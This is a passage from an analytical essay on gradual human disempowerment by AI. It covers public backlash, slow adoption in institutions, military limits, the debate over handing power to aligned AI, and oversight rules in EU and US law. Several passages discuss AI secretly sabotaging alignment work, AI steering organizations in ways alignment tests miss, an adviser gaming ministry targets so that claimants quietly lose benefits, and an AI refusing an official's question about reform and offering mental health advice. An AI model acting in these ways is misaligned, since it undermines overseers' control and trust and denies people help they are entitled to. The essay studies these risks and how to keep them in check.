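In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios treat the public as onlookers. The accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh both describe feedback in which one harm makes the next more likely, but he finds no feedback in them that slows the process. He proposes several mechanisms that could redirect it.

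One factor is how people interpret AI, because they act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, Jedlička thinks that whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused it.

Beliefs like these can turn into organized action. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and people who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of those people would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the textile workers were.

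Institutions also tend to keep their early choices. Parliament's 1846 decision on the width of British railway tracks had lasting consequences, and an early rule that only a person, not an AI, can deny someone a benefit might last just as long. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and politics differ, so dependence on AI may not grow uniformly worldwide.

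His last group of mechanisms is psychological. Some people grow attached to AI companions and may defend them politically. Others may react against AI when they feel it is taking away their freedom to choose.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that could occur before very powerful AI exists, caused by people's expectations of it. If enough people believe a forecast that humans will lose control to AI, they may prevent it from coming true.

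These mechanisms make a smooth, unopposed takeover less likely, but several of them could also speed it up. Attachment and a large AI-loyalist workforce would both make AI harder to remove, and an early decision to automate could last as long as an early decision not to. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that current protests are too small to halt AI, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His paper widens the range of possible futures but doesn't estimate how likely any of them are.

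### Would anger over electricity bills reach a benefits office?

The US elections of 3 November 2026 were a good test of whether people will mobilize against AI. CNBC counted 41 measures to restrict data centres on local ballots in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there approved outright bans and four banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

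So Jedlička is right that the public isn't passive. But the voters' stated worries were about water, electricity, land, noise and the strain on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over utility costs and pollution. These harms are local and easy to see, and a town can vote to keep them out. None of the reported concerns was about how government agencies use AI.

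The bans themselves would barely affect an office that uses AI. A 25-megawatt data centre running at full power uses 600,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Even if each disability claim took 100 watt-hours of computing, which is a high estimate, the benefits office's 600 daily claims would use 60 kilowatt-hours, or one ten-thousandth of what the data centre uses. The office could also use computers in Ohio as easily as in Oregon. Restrictions would affect it only if they made computing so scarce that prices rose everywhere, and an office that spends little on computing and gets valuable work from it would be among the last customers to stop buying.

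The anger could still spread through politics. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which may cost nearly $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a Texas organizer who said voters resented officials who close schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A legislator who wins votes this way might well look for other targets, and government AI contracts would be an easy one.

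The backlash against Medicare's AI-assisted treatment checks, which reached both houses of Congress, is a closer comparison than the data centre votes. People object to AI in government offices when it delays something specific, such as an injection. They are less likely to object when it approves their claim quickly, or underpays them by an amount they don't notice.

Farrell and Shalizi give an older example of a harm that was hard to name. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain dealers sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators mixed good wheat with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to organize against a system that looked technical and was rigged in ways that were hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect people whom AI harms to have similar trouble. But the farmers eventually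 won some protection. Illinois began regulating grain warehouses and inspection in 1871, and the US Supreme Court upheld the state's limits on storage charges in 1877.

The proposed US ban on superintelligence is an example of people acting on what they expect AI to become. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which hasn't become law, would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both AI that far exceeds human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

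Neither ban is aimed at the benefits office's use of AI, which doesn't require superhuman models. Models that agencies already have may be good enough for much routine work, and agencies could still install them during a pause on better ones. Reason magazine argued in November that the Sanders bill would criminalize today's AI. If so, the bill could cover the office's AI, but Congress would have to vote to take away tools that many people use at work.

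*Takeover Not Required* is an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its best reply to those who trust the public to step in is that people will hand over important systems willingly, and that switching them off will do more harm every year. If AI helps a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, people will see removing it as letting 100 more patients die each week rather than as a return to normal.

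The essay also notes that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would be expensive and dangerous, and President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for a minute instead. This is weak evidence, because a tribute isn't much of a reason to cut the power. In 2020 many governments closed schools and businesses for weeks to slow a pandemic, at enormous economic cost. But they acted because people were visibly dying, and an AI system that had slowly become impossible to check might never cause an emergency like that.

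### Slow institutions

The process may be too slow to worry about yet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing new methods, making products, and adopting those products each happen at their own pace. They expect AI to transform society over decades, with people and organizations mostly in control, and think a growing share of people's jobs will consist of controlling AI.

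Their argument holds even if AI keeps improving, because they think the main obstacles are laws, habits and organizations, which a better model can't remove. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. They also warn against confusing access with use. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan made the same point in slides for a World Bank conference, reporting that 40% of US adults used generative AI but that it was used in between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

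Early government trials of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs, are consistent with this. In the largest British trial, 20,000 civil servants used it in the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that, by their own estimate, they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own trial of 1,000 Copilot licences in the same months. It found no firm evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Staff used Copilot only slightly more than once a day on average. In timed tasks, Copilot users summarized reports faster and better than colleagues without it. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. In Australia's trial earlier that year, the Digital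 Transformation Agency found that only about a third of participants used Copilot every day.

The results on slides and spreadsheets are out of date, because AI has become far better at both since 2024. The low rates of use are out of date too, at least in agencies like the General Services Administration, where most staff now use AI regularly.

Other findings don't depend on which model was tested. Business and Trade staff wrote in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but timed tasks showed that it slowed them down. People may misjudge a better tool just as badly. Saving staff 26 minutes a day doesn't shorten a queue of claims unless a manager reorganizes the work, which can take years. These trials also tested only an assistant that drafts and summarizes, so they can't show how quickly a department would let AI make decisions.

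Slow adoption is a weak objection to a scenario that is supposed to be gradual. The Dutch student grants agency took about thirty years to go from storing records on a computer to having the computer make decisions using data that students entered themselves. Institutions that are slow to adopt a system can also be slow to abandon it. If air traffic controllers can't get rid of equipment that everyone agrees is obsolete, a benefits office may find it just as hard to remove AI that mostly works.

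Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people will stay in control is a stronger objection to the scenario than their claim about speed. But it assumes that people whose job is to control AI can do it well, and the evidence on human review is mixed. They also acknowledge in the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In 2025 they thought this was nowhere close, but AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies, so self-improvement no longer looks remote.

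### Guns and court orders

Governments rule partly by force, and AI has very little of it. Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that to defeat a modern army, a rogue AI would have to seize the army's weapons, build its own, or persuade leaders to order their forces to stand down. Steckler thinks the combination of events this requires is very unlikely.

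The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Most of its equipment is guarded, disconnected from the internet and operated by human crews. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. The military also changes slowly. Some US cavalry units were still riding horses in the 1940s, and the system for commanding nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

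Steckler's objection applies to an armed takeover, which the AI Establishment scenario doesn't include. Soldiers and police mostly act on information and instructions from someone else. An officer with a warrant doesn't investigate the case again before making the arrest. If software chose the suspect and summarized the evidence for the judge, it would have influenced the use of force without controlling any weapons. In *We taught machines our paperwork*, an opinion article, Kaushal (2026) writes that a lawyer who can't light a fire can still reshape a city through paperwork, and that bureaucracy suits AI for the same reason. He offers no data for his claim that AI increasingly makes the final decision on loans and university places, though his point about paperwork doesn't depend on that claim.

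Steckler's own research suggests that AI is entering the military through this kind of work. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), he finds that most of the military's AI systems help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These systems have greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran, while drones still need a lot of help from their pilots. He expects software to spread more easily than autonomous weapons, but it will also face technical limits and institutional inertia. He thinks a total war with a country such as China would lower most barriers to military AI, though some technical and industrial problems would still take time to solve.

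His argument is more useful against the claim that people could never take control back. As long as soldiers and police are human, an AI system can't stop a government that has decided to switch it off. The government would have to do without the system, but would face no armed resistance from it.

Judges can also order an agency to stop using a system, and the prospect of losing in court was enough to end Robodebt's debt calculations immediately. But a judge may hesitate if the order would leave thousands of people without an income. Since 2022, judges in England and Wales have had an explicit power to delay when an order cancelling an unlawful decision takes effect. A benefits office with no caseworkers would have a strong case for a delay, and perhaps for further delays after that.

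### Delay or prevention

Resistance can slow the transfer of decisions to AI or reverse some of it, and these two effects have very different long-run results. Suppose people initially make every government decision. Each year they hand AI a fixed share of the decisions they still make, and they may also take back a fixed share of those AI makes.

| Handed over each year | Taken back each year | AI's share after 10 years | AI's share in the long run |
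|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 65% | 100% |
| 5% | None | 40% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% | 25% |

Halving the rate at which people hand decisions to AI only delays the outcome. If people take decisions back as readily as they hand them over, AI's share of decisions settles at half.

The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would delay the scenario. If they are also right that people will control the AI they adopt, that control would prevent it. Farrell and Shalizi identify a limit on how much AI could take over, but they don't show that it is low enough to keep people in charge. Jedlička's mechanisms could prevent the scenario, but only if public anger leads offices to take work back from AI, and bans on new data centres don't return any work to people. Steckler gives a good reason to think a government could still reverse course, but not to think it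 would want to.

The rate at which people take decisions back from AI would probably fall as experienced staff retired, and it could jump after a scandal. After ten years, AI would be making 40% of decisions in a country that was handing them over slowly and 45% in one that regularly took decisions back, so the two would look much alike. Government inventories already list the AI systems that agencies have retired. To tell the two countries apart, they would also have to record whether people or another AI system took over the work.

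## Would it matter if the AI systems were aligned?

Some critics accept that AI will make most decisions but deny that this is a loss, as long as the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues what the people it serves intend. They don't see why people should want to take those decisions back.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, responds to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes. He finds their argument convincing only if AI is misaligned or power ends up with a small group of people. He can imagine everyone losing power to aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

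### Could handing over leave people better off?

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over the economy once AI does the work. Davidson replies that the income would then go to the people who own the companies and machines. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. He accepts that a few owners might end up with most of the wealth, but then people, though far fewer of them, would still be in charge.

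In a comment on Davidson's essay, one of the paper's authors replied that a government can collect money in someone's name without giving that person any say over it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from officials who collected duties for the Crown in about the thirteenth century. The king had a lot of say over those duties and could spend the proceeds, but the monarch no longer really has that power.

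Another reader objected that kings didn't lose this power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament, and later kings knew what might happen if they did the same. Both readers have a point, because the early losses were violent but the royal veto then fell out of use peacefully. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708, though the legal right to refuse still exists.

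Davidson argues that people should want to hand control to aligned AI. He calls humans "selfish, close-minded, incompetent" and thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from aligned AI that would govern better. He also thinks the handover could increase "our effective control of the situation".

He means control over results. An airline passenger who can't fly a plane is more likely to reach Madrid if she leaves the flying to the pilot. She can't judge the pilot's decisions or make different ones, so she has no effective control over them, but she doesn't need it. She can also choose another airline next time. The benefits office in year ten is more like a passenger who can never leave the plane, so it has to be right to trust its AI systems.

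Davidson would also leave most of the work on this problem until later. A coup or a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but during a gradual loss of control, people would see what was going wrong and could use AI to help fix it. This is a good reason to work on sudden dangers first. But Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal also developed over years, with early warnings, and still took about five years or more to reverse. Another drawback of waiting is that the people who could do the work by hand may retire in the meantime.

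He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of superhuman AI systems could work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. If they were honest, they would probably solve the problem. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI seeking power. But this argument applies only once AI is superhuman, and an office can come to depend on much weaker systems years before then.

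### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

A participant in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that leaders with truthful AI could ask it whether they were about to lose power. He expected officials, shareholders and board members to ask how each proposed arrangement would affect their own position, and to reject any that would leave them powerless. They could do this out of self-interest, without needing to cooperate or care about anyone else.

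One of the paper's authors replied that leaders have less freedom than this assumes. A prime minister or chief executive mostly does what the institution requires, such as keeping the state strong or making the company grow, and gets status and money in return. He also imagined an official asking an AI system for advice and being told that only a massive reform of government would help. The system would then decline to explain how to achieve this, because destabilizing the government is illegal, and would offer mental health advice instead.

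Whether a warning helps depends on why people are losing control. The director of the benefits office didn't realize in year five that her staff were losing the ability to decide claims. An honest system could have told her, and she might have kept some caseworkers deciding claims by hand. But the directors of the tax and benefits agencies in the prisoner's dilemma already knew they would both be worse off. A warning would change nothing for them, although an AI adviser might help them reach an agreement.

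Leaders can also ignore advice they don't like. Australia's government had a lawyer's warning about Robodebt before the scheme began.

Arguing against his own view, Davidson also suggested that companies might not sell truthful AI, because customers prefer flattering AI and truthful AI might make the companies look bad. Governments might prefer systems that justify their plans. Eventually, even the leaders of AI companies might have no system that would tell them the truth about where things were heading. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment, which makes this more plausible.

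Davidson found this argument stronger than he had expected but still didn't think the risk was large. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to questions they can't check. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own use. He may be right about a company's leaders, but a minister who buys an ordinary commercial model gets one shaped by what sells.

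### Aligned to whom?

So far "aligned" has meant serving what people intend, without specifying which people. The same *Gradual Disempowerment* author pressed Davidson on this. He argued that if the US government's AI systems were aligned to the state in general, no person would have real power and officials would just approve what the systems proposed. If the systems were aligned to the president, the country would be moving from a republic to a personal dictatorship, and he expected both the state and the public to fight that.

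The difference shows up in ordinary policy too. Suppose a disability benefit pays £100 a week to 200,000 people, and the finance ministry wants to cut its cost by 5%, or £52 million a year. The minister has promised to make the saving but faces an election in six months. Her ministry's targets are to save the money without increasing refusals or appeals. The law entitles everyone who passes a medical test to the full £100. Four honest and competent AI advisers receive the same file.

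| The adviser is faithful to | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The minister | Announce a review now and cut the payment to £95 after the election | She makes the saving without angering 200,000 claimants before the vote |
| The ministry's targets | Make everyone renew their claim each year on a long form | If 5% of claimants don't return it, the ministry saves £52 million without refusing anyone |
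| The law | Keep paying £100 unless parliament changes the rate | Everyone who passes the medical test is entitled to it |
| Citizens | Keep the payment and raise taxes | A £5 cut costs each claimant £260 a year, while the tax costs each of 30 million taxpayers about £1.73 |

None of the advisers has malfunctioned, and each would pass a test of whether it served its principal. Even "citizens" is an ambiguous principal. If 55% of them wanted the cut, an adviser that followed the majority would recommend it, but one that compared the harm to each person would not.

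The adviser that follows the targets comes closest to an AI Establishment. About 10,000 people would lose their benefit over a form, though perhaps nobody in the ministry wanted that. The ministry's reports would show the saving and a steady number of refusals, so the minister might not find out for years.

Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't see such a problem coming and change the AI's goals. In the example, the minister could do this if somebody counted the unreturned forms. Davidson also asked why AI aligned to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. It might, but most ministries measure those purposes with targets like those in the example, and somebody has to decide what the AI should do when a target and a purpose conflict.

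### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

*Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People hand over decisions when AI makes them alone, or when a person is officially involved but in practice does whatever the AI recommends. They hand over trust when the AI could seriously harm them if it tried, and they are relying on it not to. An office can hand over decisions without handing over trust, or hand over trust while the AI makes few decisions.

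He gives small examples from his own programming. When he let Claude write most of his code, he was trusting it not to insert security flaws that he wouldn't notice. When he later stopped choosing how to organize the code and accepted nearly every suggestion, he handed over decisions too.

People can hand over decisions to an AI without the AI overruling anyone. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who trusts a grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but studying the vizier is a better way to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour. By this test, the benefits office hands over its decisions in year five, even though the caseworkers still officially make every one.

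An AI can be trustworthy and still be the wrong choice to make decisions. Kokotajlo imagines the board of a growing nonprofit choosing a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board and become impossible to fire. Another would always be honest and obey every instruction, but has a different attitude to risk and could gradually take the organization in a direction the board never wanted. Alignment tests that look for lying and disobedience would catch an AI like the first candidate but not one like the second.

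Kokotajlo expects powerful people to trust AI systems too early but wait too long to let them make decisions. AI systems might run their own data centres and improve themselves while the evidence of their loyalty was still weak. Meanwhile, officials would insist on approving decisions that the AI could make better. If he is right, requiring human approval for every decision could falsely reassure people, because the AI might already be able to do great harm.

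A reader objected that Kokotajlo's idea of trust is hard to pin down. A company's employees could destroy it if they all agreed to, but people don't usually say that the shareholders have entrusted the company to them, because the employees have good reasons not to destroy it. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, and whether one AI system or several competing ones hold power. Kokotajlo replied that he was somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. Another reader asked about a president who makes every decision himself but relies on briefings written by AI. That case matters most near the top of government, where AI mostly provides information and drafts documents.

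### Might AI hand power back?

Handing over might not be permanent, even if people can no longer take power back by themselves. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might return decisions to people for several reasons:

- They might conclude that people had handed over by mistake, for example because they overestimated some outside danger.
- They might finish a limited task, such as preventing a coup, and leave what comes next to people.
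- They might be unable to go further without becoming more capable or facing unfamiliar situations, and have no way to ensure that they would still be trustworthy.
- They might discover that they were misaligned but still be honest enough to say so and step down.

The last possibility is a lot to expect of a misaligned system, but it is reasonable to want the others from an aligned one. The essay concludes that people should keep their decision-making institutions running in the meantime.

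Those institutions also need people who can do the work. Suppose a change in the law in year twelve produces a kind of claim that the benefits system handles badly, and the system reports this and recommends that people decide those claims. If they make up 10% of the total, that is 60 claims a day. At 45 minutes each, the office would need six full-time caseworkers who know how to decide them, but it has almost none left. The office couldn't take the decisions back, even though the AI would be doing exactly what its designers hoped for.

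### How could anyone tell that AI was aligned?

The case for handing over decisions depends on knowing that the AI is aligned. In the discussion of *Types of Handoff to AIs*, one participant argued that handing over all decisions would probably go well only if the AI did not seek power for itself. The AI would also have to be wise and competent at open-ended tasks whose results are extremely hard to check, such as choosing an AI company's safety strategy, and really be trying to do them well. The participant suspected that competence and effort on such tasks might be bigger obstacles than power-seeking.

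Another participant quoted Anthropic's own assessment that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, probably couldn't carry out significant subtle sabotage without it often becoming obvious. That is evidence of the model's limits rather than its aims, and a more capable model might hide sabotage better.

A benefits office can't tell whether an AI system is aligned by reading the developer's test results, which may not cover anything like a disability claim. The office would have to test the system on its own cases and have people who can still recognize a bad decision check the results.

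### Good decisions that nobody can question

Even perfect alignment might not be enough. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher discusses "algocracy", a system in which algorithms organize the information behind public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He doesn't mean that computers seize power for themselves. He argues that governments may force people to obey decisions only if those people can take part in making them and understand how they are made. Algorithms that are too complex to follow reduce both participation and understanding, so relying on them threatens a government's legitimacy even when the decisions are good.

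He thinks people need more than a rough idea of how the system works. A taxpayer who knows only that software flags likely tax evaders can't challenge being flagged. She needs to be able to examine the factors the software used, though she doesn't need to see every line of code.

Danaher doesn't want to dismantle such systems, because they can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies would miss and might be less biased than officials. But he finds problems with the obvious remedies. If experts review the software, the public has to trust the experts instead. If everyone has a personal AI assistant to explain government decisions, somebody else still has to build them, and people may simply defer to them. He gives the example of chess, where teams of people and computers played best at the time, but top human players could make poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too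 often.

Chomanski (2022) replies that this compares AI with officials who don't exist. He imagines Queen Oona, who tries criminal cases herself. She is harsher when hungry, and she wants to please the nobles. A sage begins to advise her but never gives reasons. Independent auditors find that the queen judges more accurately with the sage's advice, and that the sage alone would be more accurate still. Chomanski thinks we should welcome the sage, and perhaps even want the queen to defer to her.

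Human judges may not explain their decisions much better than AI systems do. Chomanski cites research in which judges said they had considered a defendant's ties to the community when setting bail, but mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. He also argues that most voters already know very little about how governments make decisions, so they have little to lose if software makes those decisions.

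His reply works best for questions with a right answer, such as whether the accused committed the crime. Auditors can check the sage's verdicts against the truth, at least in principle. They couldn't do that with the four advisers on the benefit cut, who agreed on the facts but disagreed about whose interests should come first. The story also assumes that there are still competent auditors, which the benefits office no longer had by year ten.

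Not every voter has to understand a decision for someone to challenge it. Most Australians probably never learned how Robodebt averaged income, but a few lawyers, tribunal members and journalists did, and their understanding gave everyone else some protection. That protection disappears if nobody can understand a decision.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, accepts that secrecy and complexity can make a government illegitimate, but only because they lead to violations of people's rights or of rulers' duties to them. He argues that software doesn't seem to have such duties, so critics of algocracy need a new argument. One possible answer is that the minister who installs the software still has those duties. If she can't explain to a claimant why his payment stopped, she has failed in her duty to him, however good the software is.

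Legitimacy also matters in practice. Abiri defines it as people's belief that those with power over them have a right to it, and thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Social media companies gave far more people a way to speak in public, but many of those people objected to a few firms deciding what others would see. Abiri cites research showing that people are more willing to accept decisions that go against them if the authorities explain their reasons and listen. An office whose AI was usually right but couldn't give reasons might therefore face more appeals and protests than one that made more mistakes but explained its decisions.

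Other writers think the stakes are too high for such concerns to decide the matter. In 2026, Forethought published an argument for handing over to AI that reflects carefully on moral questions, on the grounds that such AI would be less likely than people to commit a moral catastrophe. Forethought answers the objection that this would take away people's say by arguing that carrying on without a handover would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. That might justify a handover in an emergency, but the people affected would have to take the AI's word for the right answers to moral questions.

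People could also choose to defer to AI and still govern themselves, as long as they could change their minds. Suppose voters let an AI system set the disability payment, and a later parliament could overrule it or return the job to officials. Even if parliament never used that power, the AI would govern with the voters' continuing permission. That permission would mean very little, however, if parliament kept the legal right to end the arrangement but had no other way to make the next payment to 200,000 people.

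## What could keep people in effective control?

A parliament that lets an AI make decisions keeps effective control only if someone can tell when the AI is deciding badly and the office can run without it. Governments have begun to write the first condition into law but have paid much less attention to the second.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject the system's output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules come close to requiring effective control, though neither article sets a minimum time for a review.

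These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were running late.

| High-risk AI system | Start of the oversight duties |
|---|---|
| New stand-alone system | 2 December 2027 |
| New system inside a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
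| Other older system | Only if its design changes significantly |

Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could use it for twenty years without meeting these duties, provided it never changes the design much, which gives the bank a reason not to improve it. The regulation also no longer requires organizations to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support their learning.

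The AI Act leaves existing data protection law in place, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that software makes alone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) describes such decisions as made "without meaningful human involvement" and links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

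The limit blocks the fifth degree of delegation, where AI decides alone. An office can try to satisfy it by merely having someone click "approve", and a regulator would then have to show that the approval was a formality. The Schufa ruling on credit scores makes this workaround harder, because the court looked at how heavily the bank relied on the score.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission's proposed reform would move it away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. An early draft from the member states seemed to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had to agree its own before talks could start, so the reform was not yet law (White,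 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### The American deadline

The US Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-21 gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply seven safeguards to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Agencies must test each system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. Someone in the agency who didn't work on the system has to review the assessment, and an official has to sign to accept the risk.

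Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the safeguards. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, but must justify the waiver in writing and renew it every year. The memo's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so a federal agency could run a system like Robodebt without applying any of the seven safeguards.

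FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done. The Department of Labor said it had paused or stopped every AI use that did not meet the requirements. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance records for its 90 deployed high-impact systems, and retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered nor published an update.

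Other agencies decided that systems they had labelled high-impact were not high-impact after all. The Department of Energy did this with two versions of Microsoft Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These may be fair corrections, since an office assistant seldom decides anybody's rights. But relabelling a system takes much less work than testing it, and the agency that uses the system makes the decision itself. Relabelling may partly explain why FedScoop found so few waivers.

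The independent reviewer also works for the agency, and some American officials have recently become easier to fire. Caputo notes that in June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a ninety-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. The administration has also moved some career officials into jobs where it can fire them at will. A reviewer in such a job risks losing it by criticizing a system her superiors want.

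### Niu's four countermeasures

Rules like these require an agency to oversee its AI but give little guidance on how to arrange the work. Niu proposes four changes to the work, each meant to counter a different way an adviser could gain power.

The Tang messengers gained power by controlling what the emperor saw. To prevent this, an AI system would attach a record of what it left out. For a benefits claim, the record would list separately the documents the system used, those it rejected, and those it cut for length, with a standard reason for each. Software can produce this record easily, but a caseworker with four and a half minutes won't read a list of 300 rejected documents. The record is more useful to an auditor, who could search thousands of cases and discover, for example, that the system usually drops letters from physiotherapists. The record would not include documents that the system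 never found.

Another change would make drafts harder to approve by requiring officials to wait, open the evidence or write down their reasons before signing an important decision. Niu doubts that companies under competitive pressure would do this voluntarily, and wants governments to require it through regulation and purchasing contracts. Staff could still get around the writing requirement by asking a chatbot for their reasons.

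A third change would separate the people who improve a system's scores from those who decide whether it is safe to release. Niu cites an American health algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. It gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and the error stayed largely hidden until outside researchers checked. In the example of the disability cut, a separate team might have asked why 10,000 people had stopped returning their forms. Such a team would slow down every update. Niu would judge its independence by whether it has ever delayed or blocked a release, though a team working with careful developers may rarely need to.

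Finally, every important recommendation would come with a case against it, and an official would record which side she accepted and why. This would make disagreement a routine requirement, whereas Zhao Gao's officials risked prosecution for disagreeing with him. The official would have twice as much to read, though, and compulsory objections can easily become a formality. If the same AI model writes both sides, both may also omit the same fact.

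Niu has not tested any of these measures. The experiments on reviewers give the most support to a simpler one, in which people record their own answer before they see the AI's.

### Using AI to inspect the government

More checks can also make a government harder to understand. Caputo calls the accumulated burden of procedures the "scrutability tax". The US government took three years to change one number, its limit on fine soot in the air. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and introduced the new rule with a 200-page explanation. Caputo's "Fourth Settlement" would use AI to help outsiders examine such records and change administrative law in three ways.

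First, agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use in official decisions, covering its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. Second, if an agency changed a system enough to alter the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through the legal process for changing a rule. Third, courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if it had audited its AI against set standards. One audit could support many decisions, so Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

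The rule about changes would help with the benefits office's problem, where the supplier adjusted the system and nobody could work out which claimants had lost money. It would also stop a supplier from quietly changing policy through an update. But it is hard to decide which changes should count. The office decides about 150,000 claims a year, so an update that altered only 1% of them would affect 1,500 people. If an update of that size triggered a legal process, the office might put off useful corrections, but if it didn't, a series of small updates could add up to a new policy.

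This remains a proposal, though parts of it resemble current rules. OMB already tells agencies to reassess a high-impact system after a significant modification, but the reassessment is internal. Relying on audits is also a weakness, because judges who defer to an audit they can't follow are still trusting experts, just different ones.

### Keeping the ability to do without AI

An office can meet all these requirements and still be unable to switch its AI off if too few of its staff can do the work without it. Suppose the benefits office had kept ten of its sixty caseworkers to decide 100 randomly chosen claims a day by hand. At £40,000 each, they would cost £400,000 a year, less than a fifth of what the office saved by shrinking to six. If every caseworker, including the new ones, could train two more a year, the office would have more than sixty within two years. In 2013 the US Federal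 Aviation Administration likewise encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could weaken their skills.

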